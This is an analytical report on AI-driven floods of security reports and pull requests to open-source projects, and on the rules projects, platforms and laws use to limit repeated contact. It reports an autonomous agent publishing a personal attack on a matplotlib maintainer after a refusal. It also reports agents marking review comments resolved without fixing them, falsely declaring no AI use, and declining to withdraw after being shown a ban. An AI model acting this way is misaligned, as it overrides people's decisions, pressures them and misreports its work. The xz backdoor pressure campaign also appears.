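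In early 2026, Stenberg told the FOSDEM conference that about one report in six used to be real, but by then only one in 20 or 30 was. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that asking reporters a question no longer helped much either. A reply normally shows whether the sender understands the report, but Stenberg kept getting effusive apologies in a chatbot's style. The maintainers were talking to a person who pasted their messages into an AI tool and sent back its answers.

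Stenberg had already tried several ways to stop the slop. In a 2025 announcement that OSnews quotes, he added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, and promised to ban anyone who sent slop. Reporters answered honestly three or four times, then stopped admitting that they had used AI. Signalling theory predicts this, since anyone can tick "no" without effort, while those who ticked "yes" could expect a string of questions to test their understanding.

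Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation score after a bad report, but a newcomer has no reputation to lose. Publicly shaming reporters worked a little better, though not well enough.

Stenberg also considered charging reporters a fee and refunding it if the report was sound. Paying it would be a signal in Spence's sense, because it would cost people with good reports less on average. With a $10 fee, someone with a 90% chance of being right would expect to lose $1, and someone with a 5% chance would expect to lose $9.50. But Stenberg thought a fee was too hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

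curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. It had offered between $500 and $10,000 for each vulnerability, and Stenberg suspected that the money was attracting the slop. The first few days suggested that ending it made little difference. Money can't have been the only cause in any case, because somebody in the FOSDEM audience described a 600% increase in such reports at a project that had never paid a bounty.

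The reports changed in March, and by April, when Stenberg wrote *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop was no longer a problem. Genuine vulnerabilities made up 15% to 16% of reports, a share at least as high as before AI. A much larger share of the others described real bugs. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and by late May curl was receiving more than one a day, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*.

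A rough calculation shows why the team's workload didn't fall when the reports improved. When two reports came in a week and 5% were genuine, the team had to reject about two a week. When seven came in and 15% were genuine, it had to reject about six and also handle one real vulnerability. For each real vulnerability, the team has to write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. Stenberg's October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), put the work at hours to days per issue and note that better reports take more time.

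In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg ignored one report that came to a private email address. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes relief within days and virtually no downsides for the people involved. This supports the objection that a maintainer can stop answering, at least for a while. But after the pause, Anthropic reported a flaw serious enough that curl brought its next release forward. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that curl had rated high severity. The maintainers would have missed it if they had stopped reading reports for good.

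Stenberg's post *ignore the slop* (2026) gives other reasons to keep reading vulnerability reports. curl had received hundreds of them over the previous few months. All involved AI to some extent, and they were typically accurate, so ignoring them would leave users exposed. Some maintainers also sell support contracts that commit them to secure releases.

The curl team also cannot simply refuse to deal with minor vulnerabilities. Real ones get an entry in a public catalogue called CVE, and Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the catalogue has an appeals process, so if curl declined to create an entry for a real vulnerability, somebody else would. A reporter can therefore continue after the team has said no, and the team knows this when it decides.

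For several days in October, curl received about ten reports a day. It responded by moving all but the most serious ones to its public issue tracker. Stenberg didn't expect this to reduce the work for each report but hoped more people would share it. The project also cut the number of pull requests each contributor may have open at once to two. The limit applies whether or not they use AI, as Stenberg (2026) notes in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

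The clearest case of load without pressure is an email that curl had asked for by joining OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source code. The automated message arrived on 5 November with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and the last was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The 41 real problems were often ones that no user had ever run into. Stenberg spread the findings over several days to soften the impact on the team, and almost two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs still had no fix.

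The flow of reports is uneven. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, counted eight new reports that week, none of them a real vulnerability. The newest update, *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, lists another 25 findings from the scanner, all of low severity. The team postponed them because a release announcing 19 vulnerabilities was due four days later. The same update reports a record number of first-time authors in 2026, many of whom used AI to get started. Stenberg welcomes them but now spends more time reviewing their work.

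### One bug, many reporters

The Linux kernel's security team has seen a similar increase in reports. Willy Tarreau, a developer who handles them, says the team used to get two or three a week, then about ten a week as slop arrived, and between five and ten a day from the start of 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. It also began to see duplicates every day, as different people found the same bug with similar tools.

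The security team receives reports of the same bug from different people, each writing for the first time. Somebody has to find the earlier report, check that the two match and tell the second reporter. In a May 2026 message quoted by GamingOnLinux (2026), Linus Torvalds complained that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or explaining that the bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier. A limit on reminders would not help, because these people are not sending reminders.

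Duplicates probably weren't most of the load, though. In an email thread that month, Tarreau (2026, *Documentation*) mentioned getting about one duplicate a day over the previous week. If the team was still getting five to ten reports a day, duplicates made up 10% to 20% of them.

Secrecy made the duplication worse. Reporters traditionally send security bugs to a private list, where a second finder can't see the first report. Torvalds proposed treating every security bug found by AI as public, and the senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman agreed. Joshua Peisach objected that publishing a little-known bug draws attackers' attention to it.

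Tarreau replied that if one person's AI model could find a bug, other people's models could find it too, and criminals might already be exploiting it. As a test, Tarreau had asked a local model to search all of the kernel's networking code for one class of bug. Without any hints, it found one that somebody else had recently published.

As argued earlier, ten copies of a model count as little more than one voice, so their agreement is weak evidence that a bug is serious. It is, however, good evidence that the bug is easy to find. That is useful for a security team to know, although the second or third report is usually enough to show it.

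The kernel's documentation now requires people who find a bug with AI to report it publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. A second finder can then look up the first report, if they or their agent check. Tarreau's proposed wording told reporters to leave out the code that triggers the bug and offer it to maintainers privately. He had noticed that AI-written reports seemed to draw on the documentation, so changing one page might alter the behaviour of many senders at once, whereas a project would find it much harder to reach as many people that way.

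The developers revised the guide again in November. It covers follow-ups as well as first reports, according to Pogorelec's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026). The headline of Rudra's report, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (2026), points to reporters who don't answer the maintainers, which is a different problem from persistence. Torvalds suggested the same month that the worst of the flood of AI-prompted patches might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

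### Replies that pass through a person

Some contributors do reply to maintainers, but have a chatbot write the replies. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal library called SwiftTerm, calls them "Promptsplainers". *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) describes how such a person gets a confident explanation or a sprawling patch from an AI model and comes to believe that it outweighs the maintainer's experience. When the maintainer points out a flaw, the person pastes the comment into the chat and posts whatever comes back, without looking at the code.

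The maintainer then has to read the new version and work out whether it fixes the flaw. If the contributor went silent, the maintainer would at least know to stop spending time on the request, but a prompt, fluent reply suggests that someone is working on it. The contributor may not be trying to wear anyone down. Having never understood the objection, they can't judge whether the reply answers it. According to de Icaza, even occasional encounters like this can fill a maintainer with rage. The post doesn't count them, but says they can damage a project without happening daily.

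De Icaza still generally welcomes AI contributions, and estimates that about 80% of SwiftTerm's pull requests involve AI. Maintainers used to tell people who complained about a missing feature to send a patch, knowing that most of them wouldn't, but now many do. De Icaza sees every pull request as a sign that a real user ran into a problem and cared enough to send a fix.

Stenberg's experience is almost the opposite, since many AI-found bugs in curl had never affected anyone. This is probably because people who send fixes to SwiftTerm mostly seem to use it, whereas anyone can scan curl for vulnerabilities without needing it. If so, a maintainer can learn more from a follow-up about a problem the sender ran into in their own work, even if an agent wrote every word.

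De Icaza also uses AI to even out the effort. Before reading a patch, de Icaza runs it through two AI review tools, which often find design flaws that would take hours to trace by hand. If a contributor disappears after proposing a fix for a critical bug, de Icaza cleans up the patch and merges it. The tools make each round quicker for the maintainer, but somebody has to pay for them, and de Icaza still decides what to merge.

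Like Stenberg, de Icaza has seen people penalised for being honest about using AI. He sent a small bug fix to the Godot game engine and said that AI had helped, and the project rejected it under its rules. A contributor who had not mentioned AI might have got the same fix accepted. De Icaza's team had 60 to 80 further improvements in its own copy of Godot, and now keeps such patches there.

### An agent that attacked a maintainer

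In February 2026, an agent running under the name MJ Rathbun opened a pull request to matplotlib, a Python charting library. The change replaced one function call with a faster equivalent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project had set the task aside for human newcomers to learn on. Without any person relaying its messages, the agent then published a blog post about Shambaugh and linked to it from the closed pull request. Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and several later posts.

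Part of the agent's complaint was legitimate. It argued that maintainers should judge the code and not who wrote it, and Shambaugh had not cited any fault in the code as a reason for closing the request. The expected speed-up was up to 36%, and the agent pointed out that Shambaugh had earlier contributed a speed-up of 25%. A person could fairly have raised the same points once in the pull request.

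Another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, answered that objection by explaining that agents can produce a lot of code with little effort, while a few people still have to review it by hand. He added that an easy task is more useful to the project as practice for a newcomer. The code worked, but that didn't oblige the maintainers to merge it, and they later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine to justify the change.

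The rest of the post put pressure on Shambaugh. It accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and speculated that Shambaugh felt threatened and was protecting a small domain. None of this affected whether matplotlib should change a function call. It could only make the refusal more damaging to Shambaugh, because the post would appear in searches for Shambaugh's name.

A public accusation can do more harm than a hundred reminders. Rules about how often to follow up would not prevent one, because the agent needed only one post to make its accusation. The agent's operator was anonymous and so risked almost nothing.

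The pull request stayed closed despite the pressure, and most commenters took Shambaugh's side. The agent soon published an apology, admitting that it had crossed a line and promising to read projects' policies before contributing. The apology took no more effort than the attack, and the agent kept sending pull requests to other projects.

The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Scheduled jobs had it look for projects, open pull requests, answer comments and write blog posts. The operator mostly replied to it in five to ten words, and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it was published. Shambaugh could not confirm this account.

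The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It contained instructions not to back down if the agent was right, and to push back against people who tried to intimidate it. These instructions were meant to limit persistence to cases with a good reason, but the agent itself judged whether it was right, and it treated a routine refusal as an injustice. An instruction to follow up only after reproducing a bug is safer, because the agent has to run a test that can fail.

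The case shows that an unattended agent can respond to a refusal with a personal attack, but not how many agents do. Protests of any kind were rare among the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied.

### xz Utils: pressure without AI

The best-known case of pressure on a maintainer showed no sign of AI involvement. In 2022, Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, almost alone and as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox reconstructed what happened from the public record in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

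An account named Jia Tan began sending useful patches to xz in late 2021. The following April, an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were waiting too long. In May, a third account, named Dennis Ens, sent what would, taken alone, be an ordinary reminder, asking whether the Java version of xz was still maintained because a question from the week before had gone unanswered.

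The messages grew harsher in June. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what they could do, and reminded the list that the work was unpaid. Kumar then accused Collin of choking the project. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested handing part of the project to somebody else. By the end of the month, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

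Jia Tan was merging changes directly by the end of 2022 and later took over releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of xz with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered it in March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should.

Cox's timeline lists fewer than ten messages from Kumar and Ens over about two months. They put pressure on Collin because several users seemed to want the same thing independently, not because there were many messages. Cox could find no trace of either account elsewhere on the internet and thinks both were probably fake. Nobody has established who was behind them, but if one group ran all three accounts, the pressure came from a single source.

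Giving in also looked like a relief, because Collin was being offered help with work they had no time for. In the war of attrition, the side that concedes loses something it wanted to keep. Collin had already mentioned in May that Jia Tan might take a bigger role, so the messages may not have decided the matter, but they did make it harder to put off.

Jia Tan's own persistence took the kind of sustained effort that reassures maintainers. The account did more than two years of mostly useful work before the backdoor appeared, and that effort really did show how much somebody wanted control of xz.

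The tactic reappeared once the backdoor was ready. In March 2024, an account named Hans Jansen asked the Debian project to adopt the new version of xz, and other little-known accounts supported the request. Debian's developers could have checked what the new version fixed, but they could not easily check whether the accounts asking for it belonged to separate people. An operator with agents could now run many more such accounts and give each one a history of small, useful contributions, with far less work than it took to build Jia Tan's history.

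## Rules in force: how projects, platforms and laws limit repeated contact

The rules that open-source projects adopted in 2026 mostly control who may submit work, how many pull requests they may have open and whether they must disclose AI use. Few limit how often someone may ask about an open pull request. Some older rules outside open source cap repeated contact, but only some of them treat contact by a machine differently from contact by a person.

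### Apache DataFusion

Apache DataFusion is a query engine, the part of a database system that works out how to answer a question about the data. Its open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes the project's response and reports that one account had opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts had sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had submitted over 500 in total. Lamb doubts that anyone paid much attention to that many.

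Lamb, who helps maintain the project, used to feel that anyone who had learned enough about it to open a pull request had earned a review. When there were too many pull requests to keep up with, Lamb began to match the effort put into each review to the effort the contributor seemed to have made.

Lamb (2026) writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that review comments often got what looked like unedited AI responses within minutes, which Lamb found even more demotivating than the number of requests. Lamb learned little from these exchanges and doubted that the contributors did either.

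DataFusion now allows contributors without write access (permission to change the project's code directly) only three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. Lamb justifies the limit by saying it makes people choose which requests matter most and explain their choices. The limit restores some of the signal that effort used to provide, because a contributor who uses one of the three places for a trivial fix can't use it for a serious one, even if an agent wrote both in a minute. But the limit applies to only one project, so an account active in 20 projects with the same rule could still have 60 requests open.

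The project also amended its AI policy to ask agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight. Under its *Contributor guide*, Apache DataFusion welcomes AI-assisted work if a person supervises the particular task, but refuses work from fully autonomous agents.

Maintainers also became quicker to close pull requests. A script labels prolific authors who are probably putting in little effort, and maintainers close their requests if review comments go unanswered or the replies are clearly unedited agent output. Lamb had always been reluctant to close pull requests, but came to see such contributors as effectively stealing attention.

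DataFusion also moved most of its automated tests from shared capacity to each contributor's own GitHub allowance. When it ran the tests for every contributor's change on shared capacity, they took more than seven hours to start on some days in the autumn. Test runs on the main repository now take minutes again.

The queue of pull requests has not improved in the same way. The number open was still climbing on 1 December, and Lamb doesn't expect that to change. It might have climbed faster without the new rules, but nobody has a comparison. The number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, which may be one reason for the growth. The limit of three requests per contributor doesn't restrict newcomers who open only one each.

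Some of the clearest gains came when maintainers were more persistent themselves. Lamb now requests changes far more often, even on pull requests that somebody else has approved. One pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 before the project merged it. On another, Lamb had to ask several times before the author read the lengthy comments in the code and rewrote them in their own words.

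Much of the burden of these limits falls on newcomers. Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software, past contributors, requests that other contributors have approved, and established accounts more than a year old. Lamb admits that newcomers will find it harder to build a record, but the stream of new requests had been delaying reviews for longtime contributors by weeks.

DataFusion's rules on reminders still seem to assume that a person is sending them. If an approved pull request hasn't been merged after several days, the contributor may send the approver a friendly reminder. Software marks any pull request as stale after 60 days without activity and closes it a week later, but a comment removes the label. An agent can therefore keep one open by posting an automatic comment every two months, whether or not anybody still wants the change.

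### What GitHub lets a project limit

DataFusion's limit of three uses a setting that GitHub introduced in June 2026. GitHub already let projects turn off pull requests or reserve them for collaborators, according to its *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). Under the second option, other people can still comment on existing pull requests.

GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) introduced a cap on how many pull requests such a user can have open at once in a repository. A contributor who reaches the cap can't open another request until one is closed or merged. GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* adds that drafts don't count and that a project can exempt up to 100 trusted users by name. Choinière's *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (2026) notes that the cap can be set from 1 to 1,000. Choinière left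 the exemption list empty so that the cap would still apply if an attacker took over a trusted account. Since August, organisations have been able to set one cap for all their repositories, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

GitHub added automatic exemptions in October, as Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*. A project can exempt accounts above a chosen age, or people who already have a chosen number of merged pull requests there. An operator can meet the age requirement by registering an account and waiting. The merged pull request requirement is harder to meet because maintainers have to accept the work, but Jia Tan, the account behind the xz backdoor, would have met it. Chiang cites the xz attack in arguing that limits on outsiders deal with volume but don't solve the problem of trust.

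An agent's pull requests count toward the limit of the user it works for, according to *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, 2026). Running more agents under one account therefore doesn't raise an operator's limit, and GitHub doesn't have to work out whether a person or an agent wrote a pull request. But an operator with five accounts gets five times the limit, and the curl project found that banned reporters opened new accounts.

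The cap does little to limit persistence. It doesn't count comments, so somebody with one open request can send a reminder every day. Closed requests don't count toward the cap either, so an author can submit the same change again after a maintainer closes it. The cap might encourage reminders, because an author with three requests waiting can't submit a fourth until a maintainer decides on one or the author withdraws it.

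GitHub's temporary interaction limits stop follow-ups by preventing a whole group of users from commenting, opening issues or opening pull requests for between 24 hours and six months. The group can be accounts less than a day old, people who have never contributed to the project, or everyone without write access. The limits block useful crash logs as well as empty reminders. Since late June, projects have also been able to reserve issues for collaborators. This worries Chiang more than the limits on code, because people who don't program mainly report problems through issues.

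There is little evidence yet about how well the caps work. Moraes and Wolf cite the experience of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, and Homebrew, a package manager, but they published their post a day after the June launch. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, chose a cap of seven so that regular contributors without write access would rarely reach it. Evgeni writes in *SciPy limit the number of open PRs* that the cap has been mostly invisible, with no known harm or significant benefit. Evgeni suspects that a tighter cap would do more, but found another project's limit of one unwelcoming.

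### Rules about who is writing

According to Chiang, a website that tracks AI policies listed 221 prominent open-source projects on 20 November. Of these, 24 banned AI-generated contributions, and most of the others accepted AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or human review.

Some policies also cover follow-ups. Apache Wayang's *AI tooling policy* requires a person to write everything in a pull request discussion, including answers to reviewers. Ibis' *Automated Code and AI* tells contributors not to let a language model speak for them, but allows one for translation and grammar. Ibis also forbids agents to submit pull requests that nobody has reviewed. Maintainers have to judge compliance largely by how the text looks, so they can mistake a translated message for an unattended agent's.

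The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) gives a reason, besides the time a reply takes, to care whether a contributor is a person or a machine. Reviewing is tedious, and reviewers put up with it partly because their comments may teach somebody who later becomes a maintainer. Volunteers find it much harder to justify spending their free time on comments that go to a machine. Even one polite exchange with an agent can therefore be worth less to a reviewer than the same exchange with a person.

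Autoware's *AI contribution policy* regulates conduct. Under the policy, anyone who requests a review implicitly claims to have read and understood the change and to believe it is correct. A false claim wastes the reviewer's time, whatever the author's role in the project. The rule is broken both by a person who hasn't read their own code and by an operator who hasn't read their agent's code.

AutoGPT combines the two approaches. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* is based on a May interview with Nicholas Tindle, AutoGPT's founding AI engineer. At the time, the project had around 150 open pull requests, many of them written by agents. The team had warned agents that it would automatically close any pull request that didn't follow its template, and the agents complied before the team had run the tool to close them. People still sometimes missed the template. Tindle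 said of anyone who does, "I know you're probably a person, and I'm going to be kinder."

A mistake in the template points to a person as long as agents nearly always follow it. But a careful newcomer who fills in every field loses the benefit of that inference, and an operator could gain it by telling an agent to leave a field blank.

AutoGPT also requires contributors to sign a licence agreement through a browser, which is currently difficult for agents. If nobody signs within a week, the project closes the pull request and invites the author to reopen it after signing. The requirement brings a person into the process, but a signature doesn't show that anyone is reading the later replies.

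AutoGPT's rule for answering reviewers depends less on who is writing. Some agents had been marking review comments as resolved without changing any code. The project now instructs agents to make the fix first, then reply with a link to the commit (saved change) that contains it. Replying only "Acknowledged" doesn't count as a fix. A reviewer can check the link in seconds, whoever wrote the reply.

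AutoGPT also limited its own software. It had an agent comment whenever an automated test failed, then turned the comments off because tests failed so often that the explanations became noise.

Tindle found that better documentation alone made no difference, because agents didn't look for it. The project had to put its instructions in files that coding agents load automatically. So if a project puts its limit on reminders on an ordinary web page, the people who send too many may see it, but agents may not.

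### What developers tell their models

AI developers could limit follow-ups themselves, and their published guidance contains relevant principles. *Claude’s Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, with exceptions where mistakes would be severe, where individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

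One unnecessary reminder is a small mistake, so this approach would normally leave the decision to the model. The model can take into account that the maintainer has already refused, or that it has nothing new to add, but it usually has no information about how many other copies are writing to the same maintainer. The constitution includes the underlying problem in its list of differences between Claude and a human professional. Claude works at a large scale and its copies' choices are correlated, so the same mistake can compound.

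The constitution also encourages Claude to bring work to an orderly close, or get a person's attention, if nobody seems to know that a process is still running or if activity keeps growing around a settled question. An example would be an agent still sending reminders about a request that its operator has forgotten. It sets no number of reminders after which Claude should stop.

OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* told models acting on their own to stay within an agreed scope and keep side effects small, preferring actions that people could reverse. The time a maintainer spends on a reminder is a side effect in the ordinary sense, and it can't be recovered. But the text set no limit on follow-ups, so a model had to decide whether asking again was part of the task.

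Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct*, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. If a project forbids resubmission, an agent following this code would report the failure to its operator instead of trying again from another account. If a project has no rule about reminders, this requirement doesn't restrict them, and the other provisions THE Journal reports don't limit follow-ups either. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training.

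### What agent software does with a refusal

The program around a model also affects whether a refusal lasts. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code of twelve open-source personal-agent projects, including four AI companions and four assistants. They read the code without running it, so they can describe how developers built these systems but not how often they behave as intended.

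Programs respond to a refusal in different ways. N.E.K.O, a companion that invites its user to play small games, waits longer before the next invitation if the user declines. In the assistant Leon, a model classifies whether the user's reply was a refusal, and if so the software makes similar suggestions less often. This lasts longer than a pause, but the model could mistake "maybe later" for a refusal, or miss that it was one.

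GAIA, another assistant, relies on an instruction to the model not to repeat offers the user has declined, so a refusal lasts only while the model follows that instruction. The companion Miru writes the user's responses into its record of their relationship. Feng and colleagues found no code that shows this record to the user, who may never learn how a refusal was recorded.

Some companions also treat silence as a reason to write again. Miru may send a light greeting after a long silence or an unanswered message. The add-on dylan-heartbeat periodically wakes a model to decide whether to contact the user. It sends the model's output to the user's phone unless the model produces a specific marker to stay silent, so a model that fails to follow the instruction contacts the user by default. Sentient, an assistant, has a firmer limit, because its code holds notifications back during quiet hours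 regardless of what the model tries to send.

These systems write to their own users, who may be able to change the settings. One of the ten people that Feng and colleagues interviewed made an agent's access read-only after it had altered files on their computer. A maintainer has no similar control over a stranger's agent, so a refusal will restrain it only if the operator's software recognises the refusal, stores it and applies it to the next attempt. Even then, a short pause would be more appropriate when the agent is reminding a busy maintainer about their queue than when the maintainer has given a final refusal.

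### Older rules on machines and repetition

In the US, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires a caller to have the recipient's consent before calling a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice. A live caller doesn't need that consent, although other telemarketing rules still apply. Recipients can sue for $500 per illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The Federal Communications Commission, which administers the law, ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial.

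The FCC also limits how often some callers can use prerecorded messages. Some prerecorded calls to home lines, including those from charities, don't need prior consent. In July 2023, the FCC began limiting many of these exempt callers to three calls in any 30 days. The limit doesn't apply to live calls, so a charity's volunteer could phone a fourth time and read out the same message without breaking it.

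Rules that define a machine by how it works can become outdated. The 1991 law also restricts automatic diallers, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) that equipment counts as one only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. Systems that automatically dial an existing list of numbers could therefore fall outside the definition, even though the recipient gets the same call. A rule for "autonomous agents" could similarly miss a system whose operator approves each message without reading it.

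Under a US regulation in force since November 2021, a debt collector who calls someone more than seven times in seven days about one debt is presumed to have broken the law. So is a collector who calls again within seven days of speaking to them about that debt. Both limits apply whether a person or a machine dials. Either side can try to rebut the presumption, so a collector who makes more than seven calls needs a special justification. The regulation treats calls after a conversation more strictly than calls that nobody answered. If someone asks a collector in writing to stop contacting them, federal law requires the collector to stop, with a few exceptions.

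This regulation counts each debt separately, so a collector pursuing three debts could call the same person 21 times in a week without triggering the presumption. Similarly, an agent that waits politely in each of 40 threads can still overload a maintainer. The regulation's numerical limit also covers only telephone calls, not emails or text messages.

English Wikipedia normally lets people edit without permission, but its bot policy requires a bot's operator to get approval for each task and run the bot from a separate account. The policy suggests that a bot doing non-urgent work make about one edit every ten seconds. The operator must also answer other editors' concerns, which would rule out an agent whose operator doesn't know there is a dispute.

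Under the same policy, however, editors have to stop if they rapidly make large numbers of edits that go against consensus or contain errors an attentive person would avoid. This applies whether or not they used a program, so if an editor denies running a bot, nobody has to prove otherwise.

### What each rule counts

Many of these rules depend on more than one factor. The FCC's limit restricts how many calls a certain kind of sender can make, while the debt-collection limit restricts how many calls one firm can make about one debt. The table groups each rule by its most important factors and gives a way someone could keep asking despite the rule.

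| What the rule counts | Rules | How somebody could keep asking |
|---|---|---|
| Sender type | Apache DataFusion and Ibis on unsupervised agents; Apache Wayang on human-written replies; AutoGPT's leniency and licence agreement; US robocall law; Wikipedia's approval of bots | Hide the agent, or have a person relay its messages |
| Account | GitHub's cap and exemptions; temporary interaction limits; Lamb's priority for established accounts | Use another account or, under the cap, comment on an open request |
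| Operator | Debt-collection limits, which count a firm's calls together; Wikipedia's duties for bot operators | Pose as several operators |
| Conduct | Autoware on self-review; AutoGPT's linked fixes; DataFusion's closing of unanswered or agent-answered requests; developers' guidance to models; agent software's pauses after a refusal | Follow the rule in many threads at once |
| Recipient's load | Turning off pull requests; reserving pull requests or issues for collaborators; DataFusion's move of tests to contributors' own allowances | Use a channel that is still open |

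The rules in the last row address maintainers' workload but don't measure it. A project could close submissions once its maintainers had used up their hours for the week. GitHub's cap applies to each account and sets no overall limit, so a hundred accounts with three requests each can still leave 300 open.

Counting how many messages each operator sends is hardest in open source. A debt collector is a business that regulators can identify, and a Wikipedia bot has a declared operator, but a maintainer who sees one polite reminder on GitHub usually can't tell how many others the same operator sent that day.

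## Should agents face stricter limits than people?

A limit on follow-ups can depend on what a message contains, whether an agent sent it, how the sender behaves, or which operator is behind it. There are good arguments for each approach, but the approaches lead to different decisions when an agent asks a maintainer for the third time.

### Judge the message

TCG's *An AI agent helped got rejected and retaliated* quotes the agent in the matplotlib dispute as writing, "Judge the code, not the coder." De Icaza makes the same case more carefully, arguing that AI use shouldn't disqualify a contributor who understands the problem, has tested the fix and can discuss it in review. The maintainer decides what enters the library whether or not the contributor used AI, and users rely on that decision. For follow-ups, this means that a failing test carries full weight and an empty "ping" carries none,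 whether an agent or a person sends them.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that anyone who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, because the agent claims no right of its own. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, since blocking the surrogate also blocks the patient. They say a website that restricts agents should have to point to a concrete risk and use the mildest restriction that deals with it, provided that restriction doesn't do more harm than good.

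Pattison and colleagues write mainly about commercial websites, and they accept that volunteers may need protection. They consider their principles compatible with Wikipedia's ban on TomWikiAssist, an agent that began editing the site in March 2026. Their argument is strongest for things users could have done themselves. A person may send a reminder but couldn't write 40 in two minutes, so a right to delegate one reminder doesn't obviously cover the other 39.

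A rule that looks only at content is hard to apply because maintainers have to read a message before judging it, and they lack the time. Scarlett, a maintainer of the AI agent goose, suggests in *Banning Agent PRs Won't Save Open Source* that reviewers start with the prompts and the record of the agent's reasoning, which may be quicker to read than hundreds of lines of code. (Scarlett works for Entire, which makes software for keeping such records.) That doesn't help with a bare reminder, and judging a reminder only by its content also ignores the effort a person put into sending it.

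### Restrict agents as such

One argument for limiting agents more strictly than people is reciprocity. Lamb used to treat a review as something maintainers owed in return for the author's effort, and they owe less if the author made no effort. Lamb also points out that maintainers can work on AI-generated code themselves, so going through a contributor who only relays messages adds work without adding value.

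*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how Vercel set up a team of its own agents for AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. Four weeks later, the agents were writing 25% to 35% of the project's merged pull requests. Vercel's engineer Lars Grammel advises other projects to consider running their own agents instead of trusting the community's. If a project runs its own agents, an outsider's agent has little to offer except reports of problems that the maintainers haven't seen. Flue, a framework for building agents, closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion, so the maintainers keep the report but not the code.

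Agents may also ignore requests that would stop most people. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) asked agents running on four models to fix 106 bugs from 49 projects with written rules about AI. Where the rules banned AI contributions, no agent declined for that reason in about 30 attempts per model. The researchers then told each agent which rule it had broken and asked it to withdraw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

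The agents were much better at following rules that asked for more work. When the researchers pointed out that an agent had skipped a required check, it ran the check at least 90% of the time, whichever model it used. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions to extend their work but resist instructions to undo it.

These results are limited because the agents had been told to fix the bug, no maintainer took part, and newer models have come out since. But if an agent keeps its contribution after someone quotes the ban to it, it may also keep sending reminders after someone politely asks it to stop.

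Maintainers also have to recognise agents before they can apply a rule to them. In the same tests, some agents ticked a box on the project's form to say that nobody had used AI. A strict rule therefore mainly affects operators who are open about their agents. Projects don't yet rely heavily on such rules. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) counts 188 measures against AI slop in projects' policies. Only 13.8% of them ban autonomous agents, while 48.4% provide for closing pull requests and 20.8% for blocking users.

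### Limit conduct, whoever is behind it

If the same limit applies to everyone, maintainers don't have to work out whether a person or an agent is writing. The limit also covers people who behave like badly configured agents, and gives nobody a reason to hide their use of AI. GitHub's cap on open pull requests works this way, and it can be easy to lift. Evgeni asks contributors who reach SciPy's cap of seven to send a short note saying so, and tells them they don't need to justify another request. An agent could also send that note, so the arrangement depends on few people abusing it.

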